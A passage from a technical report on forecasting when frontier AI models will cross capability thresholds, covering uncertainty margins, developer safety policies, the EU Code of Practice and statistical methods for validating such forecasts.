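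One way to include such errors is to add them to the simulation. Suppose backtests show that, beyond the error in the slope, the growth rate over the forecast period typically differs from the fitted one by 0.6 doublings a year in either direction. The central date stays in September 2027, but the 10% date moves from mid-May to mid-March 2027, which moves the starting date from August to June 2026. The 90% date moves much further, from January to July 2028.

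If past forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction, the forecaster should shift the distribution by the typical error as well as widen it. For example, if a method's forecasts have tended to be half a doubling too low, every crossing date should move about two months earlier, which is half the 131-day doubling time.

The forecasts in the METR backtest reached at most about eleven months ahead, but the one-month horizon was almost two years away, so the backtest errors give only a minimum for the margin. A bootstrap interval usually needs extra margin for past errors, but a conformal interval does not because it is already built from them.

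Each new result tests the margin. Claude Opus 4.6 came in above the 131-day trend, at about 12 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6 moves the central date for a one-month horizon from early September to mid-June 2027, which uses up most of the distance to the old 10% date after a single model. (Later results appear in the section on how forecasts made in advance have turned out.)

Developers have also tried fixed margins, such as the sixfold buffer in the early version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed between current models and a threshold. The company instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

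A fixed multiple also protects for less time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, which the policy equates with 81-fold growth, the buffer lasts less than five months. A developer that needs nine months to prepare should therefore set its margin in months and convert it into compute using the current growth rate.

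### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the duties on safety and security. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence.

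Measure 1.1 requires something close to a crossing-date forecast. A company that signs the Code must define risk tiers and describe the protections each tier requires. It must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give a justification that covers the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

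The Code therefore requires companies to describe their uncertainty, but Measure 1.1 doesn't require them to validate their estimates. They don't have to backtest their methods or report how earlier estimates turned out. They also don't have to attach a probability to a range. "Between 2027 and 2029" would satisfy the wording, but the chance of a crossing before 2027 could be 2% or 30%, so nobody could calculate the coverage of such ranges or use them to choose a starting date.

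Companies may also consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates that they produce with other companies. Pooling could help, since each company has only a few frontier models of its own. But companies that extrapolate the same benchmarks will tend to make the same mistakes, so close agreement among them would be weak evidence that the date is right.

Under Measure 1.3, each company must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The review covers how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following year. A year is a long time between reviews if the frontier time horizon grows almost sevenfold in that time. The company does not have to score its old timeline estimates as part of the review, but the EU's AI Office could, because companies must give it unredacted access to each version of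 the framework, with a date and a list of changes.

The Code combines these forecasts with repeated testing. Between full assessments, companies must run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. Measure 3.1 also lists forecasting general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency and compute use, as one way to gather information about a risk.

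### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and on 2 December 2026 the company still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. A model meets the policy's AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, which is the "dramatic acceleration" discussed earlier.

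Doubling means as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. It doesn't mean that researchers become twice as productive, since doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic's April version compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. The July version added a second comparison, with the fastest rate the company had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

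Anthropic made the change so that the threshold would not be met if progress is constant or slowing but would be far slower without AI, because in that case the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. A forecast could therefore have come true under the April wording and failed under the July wording.

The threshold concerns a rate of progress, so evidence that it has been crossed arrives late. Suppose an ability index has been rising by 14 points a year, the rate doubles to 28, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Five months after the doubling, new models average only about 6 points, or two standard deviations, above the old trend. By then, more than half of a nine-month preparation period has passed.

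Because of this delay, the policy counts the threshold as met when Anthropic observes *or expects* the doubling, so a forecast alone can be the trigger. That happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. In the 10 November version, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

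Outsiders can't check that forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic had redacted. The policy also doesn't set a probability at which an expectation counts, and it doesn't require Anthropic to test its forecasting method on past data.

The missing probability matters because the estimates have been close to the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the risks from the July models were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations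 leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

An uncertain estimate of 1.97 should lead to the same decision as an uncertain estimate of 2. If METR's later range of roughly 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor was at least 2 was close to one half. With the same uncertainty, that chance would be 10% at a central estimate of about 1.5. A developer for which acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early should therefore have its protections ready by the time the estimate reaches 1.5, instead of waiting until it can say that the threshold has been met.

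The crossing date also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who can measure only released models would therefore estimate a later crossing date than the company does.

For everything short of such a forecast, the policy relies on regular reassessment. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It no longer fixes the tests in advance. Outside review is mandatory if a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers examine the report's reasoning and evidence, which can be a demanding check. In May, METR (2026) did not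 think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But a review of one report's reasoning can't replace a record of how past forecasts turned out.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Such a pause is one of the losses that L represents in the decision rule.

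### OpenAI and triggers based on testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets capability thresholds. In 2026, a model called Astra became the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model that meets this threshold can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

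The trigger in this case was a series of tests. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met it and needed stronger safeguards. Two weeks passed between the public warning and the decision, so work on any protection that takes months to build had to start before the warning.

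Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The aim is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, from research to internal use to release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. These checks apply to models that already exist or are in training, so they don't give a date for a future crossing.

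A system based on testing still needs a forecast to decide how far below the real threshold to set the alarm. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours, tests take place every six months, and preparing the protections takes nine months. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test, and the protections are not ready until 15 months later. At 131 days per doubling, the frontier horizon grows elevenfold in that time, so the alarm level has to be about 15 hours. At 107 days per doubling, it has to be below 9 hours. Testing every three months would raise the two levels to about 24 and 16 hours.

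## Validation when few or no models have reached the threshold

Nobody can directly test a forecast of the first crossing until a model crosses the threshold, and by then the forecast is no longer needed. In the meantime, forecasters can use evidence from lower thresholds, other technologies, finer measurements, fine-tuned models or simulations. Each of these adds an assumption about how the evidence relates to the real threshold, and the forecaster has to test that assumption as well as the forecast.

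### What a handful of outcomes can show

If a method's intervals have true coverage c and the tests are independent, the chance that the intervals contain the outcome in all k tests is c^k. When a method has succeeded in every test so far, setting c^k to 5% gives a 95% lower confidence bound on c of 0.05^(1/k). The last column of the table gives the highest coverage level that conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from past errors, can support with k results.

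| Independent tests, all successful | Lower bound on true coverage | Highest conformal level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 55% | 83% |
| 9 | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 74% | 91% |
| 19 | 85% | 95% |
| 29 | 90% | 97% |

Even if three out of three forecast intervals contain the observed result, intervals made the same way could still miss most of the time. It takes 29 successes in a row to show that coverage is at least 90%.

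A conformal interval at the highest supported level is as wide as the largest past error. With nine errors, it has a 90% chance of containing the next outcome, averaged over all the sets of nine errors the forecaster might have seen. In one in twenty of these sets, all nine errors are unusually small and the interval's true coverage is below 72%, the lower bound in the same row.

A few outcomes can discredit a method more easily than they can confirm it. If 90% intervals have 90% coverage, the chance of two or more misses in three tests is 2.8%, so two misses are good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. A single miss is weak evidence, because even correct intervals miss at least once in 27% of sets of three tests.

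These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Three models that different companies released in the same quarter using the same new training method provide little more evidence than one.

### Thresholds that models have already crossed

The closest substitute is to test forecasts of lower thresholds on the same measure. The forecaster picks an early starting date, forecasts from it when models will reach several of these thresholds, and compares the forecasts with the actual dates. The table shows this comparison for METR's seven-month doubling trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in late February 2025.

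| Lower threshold | Forecast crossing | Model that passed it | Release | Months earlier than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Late September 2025 | GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | Late April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late November 2025 | 5 |
| 8 hours | Late November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | 9.5 |

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 probably accounts for some of the gap in the last two rows. All three forecasts also share a starting point and a slope, so they are closer to one test than to three.

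This substitute assumes that errors at the lower thresholds resemble the error at the real one. The forecaster can test this by checking whether the error at each lower threshold predicts the error at the next. Here it does not, since the first two crossings came 3 months early on average and the third came 9.5 months early. As a share of the forecast time, the error grew from about a fifth to nearly half. A margin for a one-month horizon should therefore allow for that growth instead of using the average of past errors.

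Starting a forecast just before a known break in the trend makes for a harder test, because it shows how badly a method does when the trend changes, which a randomly chosen start date may not. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) deliberately started their forecast in September 2024, when the first reasoning models were about to appear. Their straight-line forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress on a general ability score.

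The assumption is weakest when the real threshold needs a skill that the lower levels don't. A model can go from one-hour to eight-hour programming tasks without learning to run a laboratory experiment. The assumption can also fail when developers adopt a new kind of training recipe. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a change would put too many of the next period's new models above their upper-limit curves. A forecaster who sees that pattern at the lower thresholds should refit the curve and stop relying on the old errors.

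### Pooling errors from many series

A single AI benchmark may have only a few years of data. Economists who forecast the cost of technologies have the same difficulty, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, dealt with it by pooling the errors from 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They assumed that the logarithm of cost, y, follows a random walk with a trend:

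y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change and K is the standard deviation of the noise. In the straight-line formula used earlier in this report, an unusual result one year has no effect on the next, but in a random walk it shifts all later values. The random walk's uncertainty therefore keeps growing the further ahead one forecasts, even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

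If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the error has this variance:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from surprises after the forecast origin, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend. For m = 5 and τ = 5, each term equals 5K², so the variance is 10K² and the standard deviation is 3.2K. Because K is also estimated from the same five changes, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 and extends 8.8K in each direction.

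Suppose y for some technology has been falling by 0.1 a year and K is also 0.1. The central forecast is that the cost in five years will be 61% of today's. The 95% interval runs from 25% to 146%, so the cost might rise.

Dividing each error by the technology's own estimate of K puts the errors for all 53 technologies on one scale. Farmer and Lafond made every forecast they could from past dates, each using five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because surprises in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign and so added up. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the predicted distribution of errors fitted well. But they had chosen the strength of the correlation partly to match those errors, and averaging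 the estimates for individual technologies gave a much lower value.

In the example, doubling the variance widens the interval from ±8.8K to about ±12K. A forecaster with only five changes from one AI benchmark could not have discovered that the simple formula's intervals are too narrow.

To apply the method to AI, a forecaster could collect forecast errors from many benchmarks, scale each error by its benchmark's volatility, and use the pooled errors to set an interval for the threshold measure. This also assumes that all the series follow the same kind of process once scaled. The forecaster can test that assumption by leaving out one benchmark at a time, building intervals from the others' errors, and calculating their coverage on the one left out.

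Two facts suggest that results will be worse for AI than for plastics. First, Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. The fastest of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, whose cost typically fell by 57% a year, while METR's time horizon has been growing almost sevenfold a year, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because a time horizon isn't a cost. Second, AI benchmarks share models and training methods, so a breakthrough can cause forecast errors on all of them at once.

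The choice of series can also bias the results. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the full record. A forecaster working early in that record could not have known which ones to drop. They report that leaving out different technologies made little difference to their results. Someone pooling AI benchmarks should run the same check, because benchmarks on which progress stalled tend to disappear from public charts.

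Adding a second forecasting method does not provide independent errors either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

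### Measuring success rates too low for ordinary tests

A benchmark score of zero can hide progress. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 200 attempts will show no successes 98% of the time. A larger model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero as well, even though its success rate is ten times as high.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates by letting a model try each question until it succeeded once or twice or reached a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. This ratio overestimates the true rate when successes are rare, on average by a factor of about two if the test stops at the second success. In that case, subtracting one from both numbers before dividing removes the bias.

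They then assumed that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

P = e^(−c·N^(−α))

Under this formula, log(−log P) falls linearly as log N rises, so a forecaster can fit a line to tiny success rates and extend it. Hu and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two data mixes and predicted the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast from average success rates and another from a separate curve for each question, using loss to help with questions too hard for small models.

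| Task and data mix | Actual success rate | Forecast from averages | Forecast from single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), mix 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mix 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mix 2 | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mix 2 | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper highlights the first row, in which the question-level forecast was off by only 0.05% of the actual rate. On Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an ability that appears suddenly, the same method was off by 19% and did worse than the simpler method. These are still useful forecasts of rates that would round to zero on a normal test. But the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, or about 2.6 times the compute.

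The method assumes that the line stays straight, but Hu and colleagues found tasks on which it curved. They tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success rose increasingly faster than the formula predicts, so a straight-line forecast from the small models would have been too low. For a dangerous ability, that error would delay the warning. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts.

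Hu and colleagues propose that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task. A weak one produces the early successes, and a stronger one takes over in larger models. They show mathematically that this would produce the observed bend, while a task with several steps would bend the curve the other way. They call their test of the explanation superficial. If the explanation is right, forecasters may learn nothing from the early successes about the mechanism that eventually gets a model past the threshold.

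A forecaster can check for such a bend by fitting the line without the largest available models and seeing whether those models fall above it. The method also needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds, so it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests.

Xu and colleagues later used repeated attempts at a larger scale, in the 70-billion-parameter forecast described earlier. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes work that uses simpler, related tasks as predictors. In that work, sudden abilities were harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

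### Fine-tuning smaller models to reveal an ability early

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, in this case on examples of a single task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than ordinary prompting does, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to forecast how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

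They described each task with a flat line that bends upwards at one point:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A sets how steeply it rises from there. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model, using different numbers of examples.
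2. Fit both equations to all the scores together.
3. Extend E(D) down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, which gives the predicted loss at which the ability will appear.

For the test, they fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and held out the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The small model performed at or near chance on all four benchmarks, while the larger ones acquired the abilities during training. When they used all of the small model's checkpoints, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on every benchmark.

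They then removed the strongest small checkpoints to find out how early a forecast could succeed. The earliest successful forecasts used 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts using even less compute failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed although others using more and less compute succeeded.

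A tolerance of 0.1 is less strict than it sounds. On the invented loss curve from the first section, reducing the loss from 2.63 to 2.53 takes about 5.6 times as much compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error exceeded the lead it was supposed to provide. Snell and colleagues report, however, that many of their errors were much smaller.

The fine-tuning method also produced a forecast for APPS, a hard set of programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, but nobody could check this because Meta never built a Llama 2 model of that size. The experiment does show that fine-tuning has a similar effect on a harder task.

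This method assumes that the effect of fine-tuning follows the fitted curve down to ordinary prompting. A developer can test this on related abilities that its larger models already have, using the same gap in compute as in the real forecast. The results may not apply to abilities that combine many skills, such as running a long project, because limited fine-tuning may not teach them. Snell and colleagues tested only models with the same architecture and a similar training method.

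Post-training matters much more for some abilities than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that base models came close to the best scores of post-trained models on a knowledge test, but fell far below them on mathematics and instruction following. On tasks like the last two, a forecast based only on prompting could miss a large gain that requires no extra pretraining compute. The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models serve a similar purpose to fine-tuning but leave the model unchanged.

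### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Some thresholds concern what a model does once in a million requests. A developer might test 1,000 requests, see no dangerous answer, and then release the model to people who send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to forecast the risk at the larger scale from the smaller test.

Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour, which is rarely exactly zero, and focused on the riskiest requests. They assumed that if p is the probability for the riskiest of n requests, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.005% for the riskiest of 100 requests and 0.09% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from about 10 to 7, or by 30%. Two more falls of 30% give a p of 0.7% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 3.2%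 for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, they fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was always below 0.02.

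In a smaller experiment that was closer to actual use, the researchers had a model answer each request at least 100 times and checked the answers for substance-specific keywords. The forecasts identified 75% of the cases in which at least one request would produce an answer containing these keywords more than half the time.

The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. That may hold for ordinary users but probably not for attackers who change their approach when one fails. A developer can test this assumption by forecasting next month's riskiest request from this month's traffic. Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty ranges, and since each forecast depends on just ten values, a different sample of requests can change the forecast considerably.

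The forecasts also concern one existing model at a larger scale of use, so they don't predict what its successor will do. A developer could measure the tail in several generations of models and extrapolate from those results, but that would be a second forecast with its own errors.

Measuring the probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed by using importance sampling. The researchers steer the model towards harmful answers until they are common enough to count, then correct for the steering to recover the original probability. This gives better inputs to a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues, but it doesn't test the assumption about future requests.

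### Simulating crossings with known dates

Real data on a new threshold may contain no crossings, but a forecaster can test the method on thousands of simulated ones. The forecaster generates artificial histories with known crossing dates, adds realistic noise and gaps between releases, and hides everything after the forecast origin. The forecaster then counts how often the method warns early enough for protections to be ready and how often it gives a false alarm.

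Even a simulation without noise can reveal a weak rule for deciding when to start preparing. Suppose an ability index rises by 14 points a year and is 21 points below the threshold. A developer needs nine months to prepare, so it starts when the projected crossing is nine months away. If the rate stays the same, the developer starts in month 9 and the index crosses the threshold in month 18. Now suppose the rate doubles in month 3, but the developer keeps projecting at the old rate. It starts in month 6, and the crossing comes in month 10.5, halfway through the preparations. Starting when the projected crossing was 18 months away would have been early enough in both cases, though the developer would be ready nine months early if the rate didn't change.

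Ho and colleagues simulated sudden accelerations to measure how quickly their method would detect them. They generated artificial scores for models whose ability started to rise faster on a known date, fitted a line with one bend, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a chosen factor. With moderate noise, a doubling of the rate of improvement that affected all models took two to three months to detect. Increasing the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

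The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster initially thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method never misses an acceleration, an alarm raises that chance to only 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

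Simulations are useful only if the artificial histories resemble the real one. If the forecaster generates data from a straight line and then fits a straight line, the method will look good whether or not real progress follows a straight line. The histories should include curves that the method doesn't fit and changes in trend at times that make forecasting difficult. The forecaster can also check whether the simulated scores have about as much scatter and as many surprising jumps as the real scores up to the forecast origin.

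### The slope estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether it had met the acceleration condition of its AI research threshold with only a few data points. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated the change in pace using a method based on the work of Ho and colleagues.

The company combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It kept only those of its models that had set a new record, fitted one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with a breakpoint at each of the three previous models:

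| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes hardly differ, so the disagreement comes from the later ones. One result is just below the policy's factor of 2, one equals it and one is more than twice as high. Reporting all three was more informative than choosing one, but the range from 1.86 to 4.28 shows only how much the result depends on the breakpoint. It leaves out the noise in the scores, so it isn't a confidence interval.

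That noise matters most in the last row, where the later slope depends almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released about two months apart. An error of 2 points in one score changes a slope over two months by 12 points a year. If there were no acceleration and individual scores scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ratio would still exceed 2 about 11% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3 points, that rises to 27%. Even then, a ratio as high as 4.28 would occur only about 2% of the time, so the jump was probably more than noise, though one unusually strong model doesn't establish a new growth rate.

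The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsamples share most of their benchmarks, so their scores vary less than scores from independently chosen sets would. For a simple average, the spread has to be doubled to give the usual standard error. The index isn't a simple average, but the same problem applies. Anthropic also notes that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty.

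Anthropic ran a suitable check for false alarms by recalculating the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The system card describes this check but doesn't report how many earlier models would have raised an alarm. That number would be the most useful for judging the method, especially given the false-alarm rate in the simulations.

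Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards but that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Staff involved in the main advances said that AI had given them little help. Staff estimated in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, partly because research also needs compute. Anthropic also noted that the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it doesn't measure how much the model will speed up work on its successors.

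Later models partly tested the new slope. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. These figures are Anthropic's, as quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead. But Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score doesn't show that the frontier had returned to the old trend.

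In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported scores of 162.1 for that model (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, both above the old trend. Anthropic did not see a further acceleration, but called the picture "not conclusive". Three months after the first estimate, it was still unclear from the data whether there had been a one-off jump or a lasting change in pace.

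### When no substitute holds

Sometimes every substitute fails its test. Forecast errors may grow at each lower threshold, small models may never succeed even after 100,000 attempts, and fine-tuning may not reveal the ability. The forecaster can still publish a conditional scenario, which describes what would follow from stated assumptions without giving a probability that those assumptions are true.

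For a one-month time horizon, such a scenario could start from METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and use the three growth rates that METR fitted to different periods:

| If horizons keep doubling every | The trend reaches one month in |
|---|---|
| 89 days, as since 2024 | February 2027 |
| 131 days, as since 2023 | September 2027 |
| 196 days, as since 2019 | July 2028 |

The forecaster shouldn't call February 2027 to July 2028 a 90% interval, or call the middle date the most likely. The forecaster should also specify what would make them abandon the scenario, such as two record-setting models in a row that are more than one doubling above the fastest line.

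A developer in this position has to rely on direct tests at short intervals. If frontier horizons double every 89 days, they grow by about a quarter between monthly tests and double between quarterly ones. The tests should include fine-tuning and repeated attempts, because a model's owner or an attacker may use both.

Small samples limit direct tests as they limit intervals. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a dangerous task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Sixty failures still allow a success rate of about 5%, which could be enough for an attacker who can try many times. The test also has to be hard enough that models without the dangerous ability fail it. By July 2026, Anthropic's models had passed the highest human-based thresholds on all but two of the automated research tasks it had used to rule out dangerous ability, so the company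 stopped relying on those tasks.

Even frequent tests don't give the developer time to prepare. If protections take nine months to build and no forecast has proved accurate that far ahead, the developer can start building them now or commit to holding back any model that crosses the threshold until the protections are ready.

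## How forecasts made in advance have turned out

A forecast published before the outcome is stronger evidence than a backtest, because the forecaster can't know the answer when choosing the curve, the benchmark and the starting date. It is also exposed to events that a backtest usually leaves out, such as an evaluator changing its tasks before the deadline. But such forecasts are scarce, and most cover one benchmark and one date.

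### Scoring a forecast

Four results describe how a forecast did:

- **Signed error:** the forecast minus the outcome. A negative error means that progress was faster than forecast. Dropping the sign would hide a method that always errs in the same direction.
- **Error in months:** the signed error divided by the rate of progress. If a forecast is 10 points too low and scores rise by 2 points a month, it is five months behind.
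- **Interval:** whether the outcome fell inside the stated range, and how wide the range was.
- **Baseline:** the error of a simple alternative made on the same day, such as assuming no progress or extending the long-run trend.

### GPT-4's loss and 23 programming problems

OpenAI described an early success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, it forecast the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

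OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. It fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, the largest of which used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve had the same shape as the one for very low success rates in the previous section, but used compute instead of parameters.

This forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, but its chart shows only the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems. GPT-4's result on that group was close to the forecast. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The omitted problems are the most relevant to a capability threshold, because smaller models often show hardly any sign of a dangerous ability.

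A task called hindsight neglect describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision, given what the person knew at the time. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by how the bet turned out. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

OpenAI published the forecasts and the results together, after training had finished. Outsiders therefore had to trust its account of when it made the forecasts and couldn't tell whether it had made others that failed.

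In their 2024 paper, Ruan and colleagues registered predictions for models that had not yet come out. Their curves start from a model's scores on easier benchmarks and include no date, so the predictions can be accurate even if progress is much faster or slower than expected. Their accuracy therefore can't show whether a forecast of when models will cross a capability threshold is reliable.

### Software and hacking benchmarks in January 2026

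In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026, eleven months ahead, using the method they had chosen after their backtest. This was a much harder test than the backtest, in which some test periods lasted only two months.

There were two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The low-elicitation forecast was for a simple agent with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, limited to 50 messages per problem. The high-elicitation forecast was for the best agent anyone had built. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

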